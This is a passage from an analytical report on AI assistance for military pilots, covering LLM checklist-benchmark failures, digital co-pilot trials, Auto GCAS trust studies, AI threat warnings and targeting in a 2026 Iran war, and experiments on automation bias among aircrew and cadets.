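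It also means a buyer learns less from a demonstration. A tool that handles a given emergency two times in three will probably pass a single demonstration and has a 30% chance of passing three in a row. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a hundred, the buyer would need about 300 runs of that emergency without a failure.

Missing knowledge explains only some of the inconsistency. In 88% of the cases where GPT-5.6-sol left out a required step, it carried out that step in another run of the same task. The models also ran at a low randomness setting, so a buyer can't assume that changing this setting would solve the problem.

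Most failures were less serious than the headline score suggests. In about nine out of ten of its failed runs, GPT-5.6-sol achieved the critical outcomes but missed some other requirement, such as the final position of a switch. However, it broke a safety constraint in 2.7% of all runs. In the earlier invented example of a diagnosis aid, dangerous advice on 2% of faults wiped out most or all of the benefit, depending on how often pilots checked the advice. The two figures measure different things, but a rate of a few per cent is not negligible.

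### General knowledge against the handbook

In one failed run, a single omission led to further errors. During an electrical fire in the Cessna, deepseek-v4-pro left the standby battery on, although the handbook requires the pilot to switch it off. The model's stated reason was that the battery should probably stay armed for normal operation. The fire kept burning, and the model treated the continuing warning as one that might stay lit until someone reset it. It then opened the vents and restored electrical power, and the run ended with the warning still on. Nine of the 12 models failed every run of every electrical-fire task, and even GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in fewer than half.

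For an engine fire in the Piper, three of the four models whose reasoning the researchers examined closed the cowl flap, which controls the cooling air around the engine, to starve the fire of oxygen. The Piper handbook requires the cowl flap to be open. The flap setting in the MIT experiment was a similar mistake, since it suits most light aircraft but not the one the pilots were flying.

Better models may not fix this quickly. Yuan and colleagues compared the 20 tasks from scenarios where such shared mistakes occurred with 20 others that the weakest models had found equally hard. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded on 80% of the comparison tasks but only 40% of those with a plausible wrong answer. This is worrying for military aircraft because their procedures can differ from civilian practice and may be absent from public training data.

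Aviation exam scores are a poor guide to this weakness. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored about as well as deepseek-v4-pro on 1,200 multiple-choice questions but succeeded less than half as often in the simulated cockpit. Exam results alone therefore don't show that a supplier's tool can work through a checklist.

The researchers gave the models no emergency procedures or checklist search, so the benchmark measures what the models learned in training, not how a RAG assistant would perform. Given the right handbook page, a model would probably make fewer mistakes about standby batteries and cowl flaps. It is less clear that the page would stop a model from skipping a step it performs in other runs, or from ending a task while a fire warning is on. The test also had no pilot who could intervene, and a real pilot might catch some of the errors and miss others. Developers have released newer models since,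 so these scores should not replace a test of the tool being sold. A buyer can ask the supplier to repeat the exercise with the actual assistant and manuals, running each emergency at least three times.

### Assistants for smaller crews

European projects are testing assistants meant to let airliners fly with fewer pilots. The assistants in the two main projects do more than look up procedures, and neither has to rely on an LLM for every task.

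*Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes four flights by four test pilots in a light aircraft in Italy in May 2025. The flights were part of DARWIN, a project in which DLR is a partner. The pilots acted out drowsiness, incapacitation and medical problems in a passenger. The digital co-pilot gave alerts, took over tasks from a drowsy pilot and started an automatic emergency landing for an incapacitated one. DLR calls the trials successful but gives no measurements of workload, errors or false alarms, so the trials show little more than that the equipment can work in flight.

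The other project, JARVIS, ran a larger study. According to *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, 21 commercial pilots used the JARVIS assistant in a cockpit simulator in September and October 2025. They went through taxi and take-off, cruise, and preparation for landing, each once with the assistant and once without it. During taxi, for example, the assistant followed radio exchanges with air traffic control and helped pilots keep track of their clearances. The researchers recorded the pilots' decisions and eye movements and asked about their trust in the system. The researchers were still evaluating the data when CORDIS published the article.

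| Trial | Pilots | Setting | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learjet | 24 from the Test Pilot School | Business jet in flight | One scenario with the assistant, one without |
| DARWIN | 4 test pilots | Light aircraft in flight | None described |
| JARVIS | 21 commercial pilots | Cockpit simulator | Each flight phase with and without the assistant |

The eye-tracking data from JARVIS could be especially useful because they can show whether pilots who say in a questionnaire that they trust the assistant still look at the instruments it summarises. If they look less often but catch just as many errors, the assistant may have saved them effort, but if they also miss more errors, it has made them complacent.

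Airlines and armed forces need different comparisons from these trials. An airline that wants to fly with one pilot instead of two has to show that one pilot with an assistant is as safe as two pilots who can check each other. Comparing the same pilots with and without the assistant doesn't show that. That comparison does suit single-seat fighters, which have no second pilot, but the tasks in JARVIS are very different from combat flying.

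Commercial interest in language-model assistants is growing. In May 2026, Airbus signed an agreement with Mistral, a French LLM developer (Aviation Week, *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*). Manufacturers may soon offer armed forces these assistants as part of new aircraft, before anyone has published a good trial of them.

### Guidance that follows the crew

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has taken another approach in its Perceptually-enabled Task Guidance programme. Its assistants use cameras and other sensors to track what a person is doing and guide them through the next step, and helicopter crews are among the intended users. Such an assistant could detect that a pilot had skipped a checklist item, which LeRAAT can't do unless the omission changes the flight data.

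The assistant could also introduce a new error if the camera misreads a hand near a switch and the assistant marks the step as done when the switch hasn't moved. A pilot who looks at the tick instead of the switch then makes an omission error. Concern about crews relying on a checklist display goes back at least to a 1992 experiment with electronic checklists.

*AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) describes a related system that also monitors the pilot. It estimates workload from changes in blood flow in the brain, measured with near-infrared light. An LLM then adjusts how much guidance the pilot gets and whether it comes as speech, text or pictures. Eight pilots tested the system on preflight tasks in a virtual-reality cockpit under three conditions: a checklist with error correction, guidance that changed at random, and guidance that adapted to their workload. The random condition helps show whether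 any benefit comes from the adaptation or just from extra help.

Preflight checks are much calmer than an emergency, however, and eight pilots are too few to show how often the system would make dangerous errors in estimating workload. If it wrongly classified a pilot as overloaded, it might shorten a message and leave out a caution the pilot needed. Head-worn sensors would also have to work under a helmet, through vibration and, in a fighter, at several g.

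### Where the model runs

LeRAAT sends its requests to GPT-4o over a network. That is fine in a laboratory, but a combat aircraft can't count on a connection, since an enemy may jam it and a crew may need to stay off the radio. Sending restricted manuals to an outside company's computers could also be a problem. Schlichting and colleagues designed their software so that a developer can replace GPT-4o with a model that runs locally.

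The local model may be much weaker. The best model with downloadable weights on AeroCopilotBench, GLM-5.1, succeeded in 53.0% of runs, about 20 percentage points below GPT-5.6-sol. Even the weakest model in the table, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, has 122 billion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, it would need about 61 gigabytes of memory, several times what a typical tablet has. A developer would need a more powerful computer on the aircraft or a smaller model.

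A buyer should therefore find out which model produced the supplier's test results and which one will be installed on the aircraft. If the supplier demonstrated the assistant with a large model in a data centre but plans to install a small one on a tablet, the demonstration is a poor guide to the answers pilots will get. The buyer should test the version on the aircraft's own hardware, with the network disconnected.

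## Systems that take the controls to prevent a crash

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies the aircraft away from the ground and then returns control to the pilot. It can help a pilot who has blacked out, or who feels sure the aircraft is level when it is diving, while a language-model assistant can't help in either case. The US Air Force began using Auto GCAS on F-16s in 2014 and on F-35s in 2019.

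Auto GCAS is rule-based and does not use machine learning. Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* places it at "the leading edge of autonomy", where autonomy means acting without the pilot's approval. The system still provides the best field evidence on trust in military cockpit automation, because squadron pilots fly with it routinely, can switch it off, and could die if it fails. Researchers also questioned them in three successive rounds.

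### From terrain map to recovery

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a training flight in which an F-16 student blacked out during a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from above 15,000 feet to below 4,400 feet in seconds while the instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, radioed the student to recover. With less than four seconds left before impact, the jet rolled upright and climbed. O'Sullivan didn't know at first whether the student had woken in time or the system had acted. The recording from the head-up display, which projects flight data in front of the pilot's eyes, later showed that it was the system.

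Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, set out the steps behind such a recovery:

1. The system uses the aircraft's navigation equipment to find its position on a stored digital map of the terrain.
2. It predicts the aircraft's path over that map, using a model of the recovery the aircraft could still fly.
3. It builds a profile of the nearby terrain, based on where the aircraft is and how it is manoeuvring.
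4. It compares the predicted path with the profile, allowing for errors in the map, the sensors and the model.
5. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control once the danger has passed.

The pilot can override the recovery. Two chevrons on the head-up display move towards each other as the aircraft nears the point where the system will act, so an alert pilot can pull up first.

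The digital map was an important improvement. The first version of the system, which engineers began developing in 1984, used a radar altimeter. This instrument measures the height above the ground beneath the aircraft, so it gives little warning of a ridge ahead. Versions with the map followed between 1990 and 1992.

### The last second and a half

Acting earlier would give Auto GCAS more room for error, but it would also interrupt more pilots who were about to pull up anyway. In 1997, the American developers and Sweden ran flight tests to find out when a recovery would be too early. Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which helped the engineers spot recoveries that a pilot had started sooner or later than intended.

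Earlier work had defined a nuisance activation by height above the ground, but Niedober and colleagues report that defining it by time worked better. Pilots accepted a recovery if it was aggressive and began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment the aircraft could still clear the ground. The developers call this 1.5-second interval the nuisance budget.

A simplified calculation shows how narrow it is. If a jet dives at angle *γ* and constant speed *v*, and then pulls up at *n* g, the height it loses before levelling off is

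*h* = (*v*²/*g*) ln[(*n* − cos *γ*) / (*n* − 1)],

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 400 knots in a 45-degree dive, a 5 g pull-up uses about 1,000 feet. The jet is descending at nearly 480 feet per second, so 1.5 seconds is worth another 720 feet or so. Over flat ground, the system must therefore begin the pull-up somewhere between 1,720 and 1,000 feet. Above that band the pilot would consider it a nuisance, and below it the jet hits the ground. The real system also has to allow for the time needed to roll upright and build up g.

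The combined effect of all the system's errors has to stay within the same 1.5 seconds. If the map shows the ground 100 feet too low, that error takes up about 0.2 seconds in the steep dive. In a shallow descent at 50 feet per second, it takes up two seconds, which is over the limit. A rough map may therefore be good enough for a steep dive but not for low-level flight.

### Why preventing crashes comes third

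The developers ranked three requirements from most to least important: do no harm, do not impede the mission, and avoid collisions. According to Shapiro, the first means that the system must not cause a loss of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or put either in danger; the second means that it must let pilots fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and keep close formation.

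That order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off. Suppose a more cautious version could prevent 99.5% of ground collisions, but its nuisance activations led pilots to turn it off for a tenth of their flying. If pilots were equally likely to get into danger with the system on or off, it would prevent about 90% of collisions. A version that prevented 98% and stayed on would do better. The cautious version would do even worse if pilots turned it off mainly at low level, where they most need it.

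Pilots also have little reason to rely on Auto GCAS, because it acts late. It steps in only after an alert pilot would normally have pulled up, and the 5 g recovery disrupts whatever the pilot was doing, so waiting for it saves no work. An autopilot does save effort, because it does work that the pilot would otherwise have to do. A tactical autopilot like the one in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) manoeuvres the jet while the pilot does other things, which gives the pilot a constant opportunity to stop watching.

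Pilots could also fly lower or more aggressively because they expect the system to save them. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, warned that overtrust could lead pilots to use it as a combat tool. The system's late recovery does not remove that temptation, because a backup is most attractive to pilots who never expect to need it.

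### Flight tests and aircraft saved

The Air Force nearly missed the benefits of Auto GCAS because of a mistake in its accident analysis. Shapiro reports that it halted the programme after a study of crashes involving disorientation. In 2003, Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the study had not accounted for flying hours, so he checked the accident reports and added the hours. He concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were incapacitated. He estimated that each dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save $65 worth of aircraft.

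The testing that finished in autumn 2010 covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Test teams chose the conditions, which pilots in trouble can't do, so the recoveries were not a random sample of the situations pilots meet in service. If they had been, the result would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 550 recoveries fail. Even with this limitation, few cockpit tools enter service with as much evidence.

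Counts of the aircraft and pilots saved since then differ, partly because the sources date from different times. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, gives the highest official count.

| Source | Date of count | Aircraft saved | Pilots saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapiro | About May 2016 | 4 | 4 |
| Wetsig | After July 2020 | 10 | 11 |
| AFRL | Undated | 11 | 12 |
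| Lockheed Martin | Undated | 12 | 13 |

The manufacturer's total is one aircraft and one pilot higher than AFRL's. Both totals are probably more recent than Wetsig's article, since they include more saves. They count more pilots than aircraft, presumably because one of the jets had two seats.

Counting a save also requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. That judgement is easy when the pilot was unconscious four seconds from impact, but harder when the pilot may have been about to pull up. The Air Force originally expected Auto GCAS to save ten lives and at least 14 aircraft over the rest of the F-16's service. AFRL's count of lives saved has already passed ten. The totals don't show whether this is because the forecast was cautious, because some of the pilots would have recovered on their own, or because pilots now get into more dangerous situations.

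AFRL states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the F-16 deaths caused by CFIT. Lyons and colleagues describe 98% as a design figure, the share of historical accidents that the system should be able to prevent. The figure is therefore a prediction that assumes the system is fitted and switched on. A pilot who turns it off for a low-level flight loses its protection.

To check the prediction, a buyer needs to know how many equipped aircraft hit the ground anyway. Neither AFRL nor Lockheed Martin lists those crashes alongside the saves. Kevin Price, an AFRL specialist and former F-16 pilot, told Wetsig that the system had "essentially solved" ground collisions for the Air Force's Block 40 and 50 F-16s. The buyer should still ask for a list of every ground collision involving an equipped aircraft since 2014. Investigators should be able to show whether the system was on in each case, whether it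 acted, and whether its map and navigation data were accurate. The software version also matters because the Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the F-16 system in 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

### How F-16 pilots came to trust it

In Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust*, the AFRL psychologist Joseph Lyons recalls that many pilots at first disliked the idea of a system that takes full control of their aircraft.

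Test pilots were easier to persuade. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 of them at Edwards Air Force Base and found that avoiding false alarms mattered most. The pilots also valued the chevrons, which helped them anticipate a recovery, and the reliability they had seen in testing. The recovery manoeuvre, a wings-level 5 g pull-up, was familiar from their training.

Niedober and colleagues asked 15 engineers on the programme how much automation they would accept, on a ten-step scale. Most of the engineers (80%) chose the step at which the computer does the whole job and then informs the human. In a companion study, 65% of the test pilots chose the same step. This agreement probably helped the design, but both groups had worked on the system, unlike squadron pilots.

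*Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises squadron pilots' views from three rounds of surveys and interviews, part of a study that ran from 2015 to 2018.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
| Pilots who had experienced an activation | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

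In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and early errors made them uncertain. The chevrons helped, as did the test community's good reputation and the strong case for preventing these crashes. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, found that attributing faults to hardware also shaped trust. A pilot who blames an error on a bad sensor in one jet can still trust the design. That is harder with a machine-learned aid if nobody can explain why it gave a wrong answer.

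Saves did more than anything else to build trust. Lyons describes the video of a student's rescue as a tipping point in the second year, and by the third it had become "kind of legendary". Pilots also used PARS, a related function that flies a similar recovery on request, in training and later on operations, so they could get to know the manoeuvre without nearly crashing. A new kind of nuisance activation worried them in the second year, but by the third they understood it and knew a fix was coming.

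Even in the third year, about two-thirds of the pilots had never experienced an activation. Their trust must have come largely from other people's accounts, videos and training. This worked because the system does much the same thing every time, so a pilot can learn a good deal about it from another pilot's rescue. A video of an LLM assistant correctly diagnosing one electrical fire would be much weaker evidence, because the models in AeroCopilotBench often failed on a task they had completed in another run.

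The survey results have weaknesses. The number of pilots surveyed fell by almost half, and Lyons does not report whether the same people took part each year. AFRL also helped develop the system it was studying, although the researchers passed complaints to the engineers, who used them to improve it. The findings on trust are also little guide to how much pilots relied on the system. In the first year, some units flew with Auto GCAS off, and pilots also switched it off for formation flying and for checking each other's aircraft for battle damage. Lyons gives no later figures for how much pilots flew with it on, which would have been the best measure of whether their behaviour changed along with their opinions.

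### Whether pilots flew differently

The chevrons also show a pilot roughly how much room is left before a recovery becomes urgent, which made it doubtful that pilots would fly just as they had before, as the developers had assumed. After talking to the test pilots, Lyons and colleagues suggested that the cue might change how pilots flew. In the first year of squadron interviews, Ho and colleagues were surprised to find that it could do so on operations.

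By the third year, units had included the chevrons in training and operations for strafing, in which a pilot dives at a ground target while firing the gun. So in at least one dangerous task, pilots used the system in a way its designers hadn't intended. The chevrons might make strafing safer by prompting a distracted pilot to pull up, but they might also encourage a pilot to keep firing for another half-second. Lyons gives no measurements of how low pilots flew before and after, so we can't tell from the study which effect was larger.

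A buyer could check the chevrons' effect by comparing flight recordings from similar strafing runs with and without them. If pilots with chevrons pull up at the same height on average but make fewer very late recoveries, the chevrons are helping. If the average height falls, pilots are using up some of the safety margin that the system added. They may have a good military reason, but the buyer's estimate of aircraft saved would still be too high.

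### Adding other aircraft

AFRL and Lockheed Martin have also developed a system for avoiding mid-air collisions and combined it with Auto GCAS to form the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS). Price told Wetsig that the Air Force had lost an average of one F-16 a year to mid-air collisions. Like Auto GCAS, the combined system acts only at the last possible moment, so pilots can still practise close-in combat.

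Avoiding other aircraft is harder than avoiding terrain because another jet can turn towards the pilot at any time. Two fighters approaching head-on at 400 knots each close at 1,350 feet per second. If a position report is half a second old, the other jet has already moved about 340 feet, and fighters in close formation deliberately fly closer together than that. If the systems on both aircraft act, their manoeuvres must also steer the aircraft away from each other.

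The jets therefore have to exchange data quickly and securely. AFRL demonstrated Auto ICAS in flight in 2017, but its test data link was unsuitable for service aircraft. Amy Burns, the programme manager, told Wetsig that the system lacked only an operational link with enough speed and encryption. Price expected the F-35 version, which AFRL was developing with the United Kingdom, to have the same problem after flight tests planned for summer 2022.

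A buyer should therefore treat projected savings with care. The Pentagon's estimate of aircraft saved by 2040 can come true only if the services install a suitable link on enough jets. The software is much less able to protect an aircraft from colliding with a nearby jet that does not share its position. Auto GCAS, by contrast, protects an F-16 equally well however many other jets carry it.

### Air-Guardian

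Air-Guardian, a machine-learned system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compares the pilot's attention with that of its own neural network. An eye tracker records where the pilot is looking. The network's attention is defined as the parts of the camera image that most affect its output, which software can show as a heat map. The pilot keeps control if the two patterns match, but the system intervenes in the flying if they differ enough.

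Its developers tested it in a simulated fixed-wing aircraft and on a small drone. MIT News' *Virtual Co-Pilots And Beyond* quotes a 2026 Forbes article by Tanya Eves, who writes that the tests showed lower flight risk and more successful navigation. These results suggest that the method can help with the tasks the researchers chose, but they are much weaker evidence than years of service in fighters, where pilots face real danger and decide whether to leave the system on.

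The two systems also respond to different signs of trouble. Auto GCAS acts when the aircraft is about to run out of room to avoid the ground. Air-Guardian treats a difference between the pilot's attention and the network's as a sign that the pilot may need help, but the pilot may have a good reason to look elsewhere. For example, a fighter pilot who turns to look for a missile could register as distracted if the network is following the route ahead. The system could also miss an exhausted pilot who stares at the right instrument without taking in the reading.

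Frequent comparisons also create many chances for a nuisance activation. Suppose a system like Air-Guardian compared the two patterns once a second and wrongly detected a lapse once in every 1,000 comparisons. It would intervene needlessly about 3.6 times an hour. Auto GCAS also checks for danger continuously, but its 1.5-second limit rules out most needless recoveries. Most of the F-16 pilots in AFRL's study had never experienced any activation. Air-Guardian has no equivalent limit based on the physics of the aircraft, so its designers have to choose how large a difference in attention justifies taking control.

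If a system intervenes earlier and regularly corrects the route while the pilot is busy, the pilot may also learn to leave the route to it. The pilot may not notice a small correction, or may be unsure who is flying, whereas a sudden roll and a 5 g pull-up clearly come from the system. The network's learned behaviour is also harder to predict, and engineers can't check it against a written rule as they can check the timing of a pull-up.

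Air-Guardian could still help in situations that Auto GCAS does not respond to, such as when a distracted pilot drifts off course long before there is any danger of a crash. A developer could keep more of Auto GCAS's advantages by using the network only to warn the pilot and using a separate rule, based on terrain and flight path, to decide when to take control. The warnings could still annoy or mislead the pilot, but an error about where the pilot was looking would no longer cause the system to move the aircraft.

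## Advice about threats and targets in combat

Tools that warn pilots about missile launchers or pick out targets depend on recent intelligence, whereas Auto GCAS can use a stored map because terrain doesn't move.

### Threat warnings in the Iran war

US Air Force Special Operations Command has used AI to speed up threat warnings since the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. Its commander, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, told a Senate hearing in May that moving Top Secret intelligence to a crew would have taken human operators 20 to 30 minutes. With AI "bots", he said, a team of nine could convert the relevant data to the lower Secret level and make it available in cockpits within two to three seconds (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*).

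Some of those cockpits were on the ground. HeliOps' *AFSOC chief says AI tool a success during Epic Fury* quotes Conley referring to "a MQ-9 cockpit or a ground control station". The MQ-9 Reaper is a large drone that its crew flies remotely. Seck reports that the tool also helped crewed aircraft avoid threats, but evidence from drone crews may not apply to a pilot who is dodging missiles, because a Reaper crew can study a message without being in danger.

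The time saved could keep a drone from flying into a missile's range before the warning arrives. At 200 knots, a drone covers 67 to 100 nautical miles in 20 to 30 minutes. A delayed warning is also more likely to be out of date. Suppose a mobile launcher stays at each site for an hour on average and is equally likely to leave at any moment. After 25 minutes, there is a 34% chance that it has gone, compared with about 0.1% after three seconds.

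However, the two to three seconds cover only the transfer. If a satellite photographed the launcher four hours before an analyst reported it, the pilot still receives a four-hour-old position. A pilot who knows that messages arrive in seconds may assume that the information in them is just as recent.

### Whether the tool saved aircraft

Conley told the senators his command had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over the previous 60 days. That may well be true, but the losses published so far can't confirm it. By the time of the hearing, hostile fire had brought down two crewed US aircraft over Iran, an F-15E and an A-10. If the tool had made no difference and four losses were expected, there would still have been a 24% chance of losing two or fewer. It also matters whether either aircraft was receiving the tool's messages.

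Drone losses are more numerous but no easier to interpret. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Chief* reports that Iranian air defences shot down many Reapers and that attacks on bases destroyed some on the ground. The Air Force probably flew them in dangerous areas for much of the war because they carry no crew. The tool could therefore have been useful despite heavy losses. The losses also can't be compared with those from an earlier period of the same war, because the command introduced the tool on the first day.

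The best evidence would come from the messages themselves. For each one, an analyst would need the time it reached the aircrew, the aircraft's route before and after, and later confirmation that the launcher was where the message put it. The analyst could then work out where the aircraft would have been if the message had arrived 25 minutes later. If the aircraft would have been within range of a working launcher, and the aircrew had no other warning, the message may have saved it. Even then, the launcher's crew might not have fired, or might have missed. If missiles hit one in five aircraft that enter their range, 50 such messages would have saved about ten aircraft.

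The same records would also show any harm the tool did. False warnings may have sent crews on long detours or into the range of another launcher, and some crews may have flown into danger because the tool left out a threat. An official who counts only the successful warnings will leave out these cases and overstate the benefit, just as counts of Auto GCAS saves leave out any equipped jets that crashed.

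### What a human reviewer might have caught

Conley said the tool put people "on the loop" instead of in the process the whole time. People on the loop usually supervise the system and can step in, but do not approve each message. When a message takes two to three seconds, a supervisor has little chance to stop it before it reaches a crew, and in practice can only send a correction.

A person who reviews each message to decide whether releasing it would expose a secret source may also notice that two digits of a coordinate are swapped, or that another unit reported the same launcher an hour ago. Automating the security check can therefore remove an accuracy check that nobody had written into the procedure.

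Lowering a report's classification may also remove information a pilot needs to judge the warning. Suppose the original report describes a probable launcher that a single informant saw six hours earlier. The informant's existence may be the most secret part. If the software removes both that and the word "probable", the pilot sees the same map symbol as for a launcher that three sensors have just confirmed.

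A missing message is even harder to notice. If the software wrongly rejects a report as irrelevant, the crew sees an empty stretch of map, and a pilot who takes that as a sign of safety makes an omission error. The tool may still be much better than waiting half an hour, and a crew would probably accept a few more errors to get a warning in time. But the command can only judge whether faster warnings justify the added errors if it knows how often reviewers used to correct or stop a message, which it should have measured before it ended their review.

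### Software that finds targets

Much of the AI that affects a pilot's choice of target is not on the aircraft. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Stanley (2026) credits two staff systems, Maven Smart System and War Data Platform, with enabling US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks in the Iran war. Maven combines data from many sources and uses machine learning to help staff identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that, before the Iran war, an Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

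The number of targets struck does not measure how many of them were correct. If 20 people do the work of 2,000, far fewer people can notice a mistake before the target reaches a pilot. The pilot may also not know that software proposed the target. A crew that trusts a target because headquarters approved it could therefore be relying heavily on AI, even with none in the cockpit.

Software in a fighter could do a similar job on a smaller scale by comparing the jet's own camera or radar images with examples of known vehicles. Armed forces publish little about how well such aids perform in combat. The aids usually give a label with a score, such as "launcher, 98%", and a pilot could easily mistake the score for the chance that the label is right.

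It would be a serious mistake to assume that a "launcher" label is as reliable in combat as in testing if launchers are rare, because trucks wrongly labelled as launchers can then outnumber the real ones. Suppose the software correctly labels 95% of launchers and wrongly labels 2% of trucks as launchers. In a test set with equal numbers of each, a vehicle labelled "launcher" is one 98% of the time. On a road with one launcher and 199 trucks, the software will label about four trucks as launchers, and the chance that a "launcher" label is correct falls to 19%.

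RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* recommends corroborating a model's identification with other kinds of intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources. In the example, suppose a second sensor picks up launchers' radio transmissions, detecting 80% of launchers and falsely matching 1% of trucks. If its errors are independent of the first sensor's, a vehicle that both identify as a launcher is one 95% of the time. A second image from the same camera would add much less, because whatever made a truck look like a launcher the first time would probably do so again.

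### An offline assistant for image analysts

A language model could also help by looking up what a target should look like. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built a RAG assistant that runs offline on a laptop, for Brazilian Air Force analysts who identify radars and antennas in reconnaissance images. The software retrieves 20 passages from the manuals, reranks them with a slower, more precise model, and gives the LLM no more than the top five.

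In the first trial, four analysts and the assistant took a ten-question multiple-choice test on the basics of radio waves and antennas, a task very different from combat flying. Three analysts scored 10, and the fourth analyst and the assistant each scored 8. The assistant finished in 7.1 minutes, while the analysts took 26.5 minutes on average.

The assistant achieved that time by giving only the letter of each answer. When it also gave justifications, which an analyst would need in order to check the answers, it took 20.3 minutes. That is about two minutes per question, far too slow for most decisions in a cockpit. A smaller model answered in under three seconds without justifications, but it got only seven questions right, and only five when it included them.

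None of the analysts used the assistant in the trial, so the trial provides no evidence on whether they would catch its errors. Dantas and colleagues plan to test that next. A squadron should also be cautious about how the assistant handles feedback. When a user gives an answer a thumbs-down with a comment, the comment automatically becomes a rule for later answers. In one test, this made the assistant put target descriptions in numbered lists, which is harmless. But a mistaken comment about how to recognise a radar could affect every later user, without the new assessment that the FAA expects when a system changes.

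### French aircrew choose between a person and a machine

Three recent experiments with military participants found little sign that they blindly accept AI advice, which many critics of military AI fear crews will do. If anything, the results point towards algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm even when its advice is as good as the alternative.

The study most relevant to pilots comes from the French Air and Space Force Academy. In *Confiance et biais d’automatisation*, Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024) recruited 37 student pilots (average age 24) and 37 operational fighter pilots and navigators (average age 38). Everyone in the experienced group had flown real close air support missions, in which aircraft attack targets near friendly troops.

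The participants imagined they were flying such a mission. A joint terminal attack controller, a soldier who guides aircraft from the ground, sent them one satellite image, and an autonomous drone with AI sent another. Both images matched the description of the target but showed different places. Participants had five seconds to click on the image that showed the target. A label gave the reliability of each source as 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Each of the 16 combinations came up four times, for 64 trials in total.

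| Stated reliability | Students who chose the human's image | Experienced aircrew who chose the human's image |
|---|---|---|
| Human higher | 76% | 89% |
| Equal | 60% | 71% |
| AI higher | 37% | 28% |

Marchand and colleagues had predicted that the experienced group would favour the AI when the two sources were equally reliable, but that group clearly favoured the human. Its preference was just as strong when both sources were labelled 20% reliable as when both were labelled 90% reliable. The students' preference was weaker and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07), as could the difference between the groups (*p* = 0.08). The groups differed in both age and experience, so the results can't show which mattered.

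Only part of the 28% in the last row probably reflects aversion to the AI. Experienced aircrew followed the source with the higher rating 89% of the time when it was the human and 72% when it was the AI. With no preference for either, both figures would have been about 80%. So roughly 20 of the 28 percentage points probably reflect a general tendency not to follow the ratings every time, and only eight or nine reflect a preference for the human.

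Ignoring the ratings could still lead pilots to make more errors. Suppose the AI is 90% reliable and the human 70%, their errors are independent, and exactly one of them is right. A pilot who always chooses the AI will then be right 79% of the time, but one who chooses it in only 72% of cases will be right 63% of the time.

The researchers balanced each pair so that neither image was the more likely choice. Because there were no right answers, the experiment could measure preference but not error. The experienced aircrew may also have brought a sensible habit from real missions, where a controller can answer questions and may know where the friendly troops are. The controller in the experiment could only send a picture.

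### Cadets at West Point

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Half of the advice was wrong.

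In the easier trials, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets made a commission error, switching to the AI's wrong answer, in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These rates are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model estimates rates of 8.3% for cadets, or about one in 12, and 18.2% for civilians.

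The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, but these figures are probably misleading. The AI was right in only half of the trials, so cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. Yet they had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice, so their first answer must often have matched the AI's. The figure seems to include trials in which cadets agreed with the AI and kept their correct answer.

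Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of trials with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, so they showed no clear preference for either. They switched more often when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" (8.5% of trials) than when told it was still being tested (4.6%).

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the cadets less prone to automation bias, but the cadets were also better at the task, which may explain some of the difference. The civilians got only 52% right in practice, barely better than guessing, and people who can't identify an aircraft themselves will struggle to spot bad advice. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. However, the cadets were surveyed three years after the civilians, so they also had more time to learn about AI's mistakes.

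### Israeli personnel approve or reject strikes

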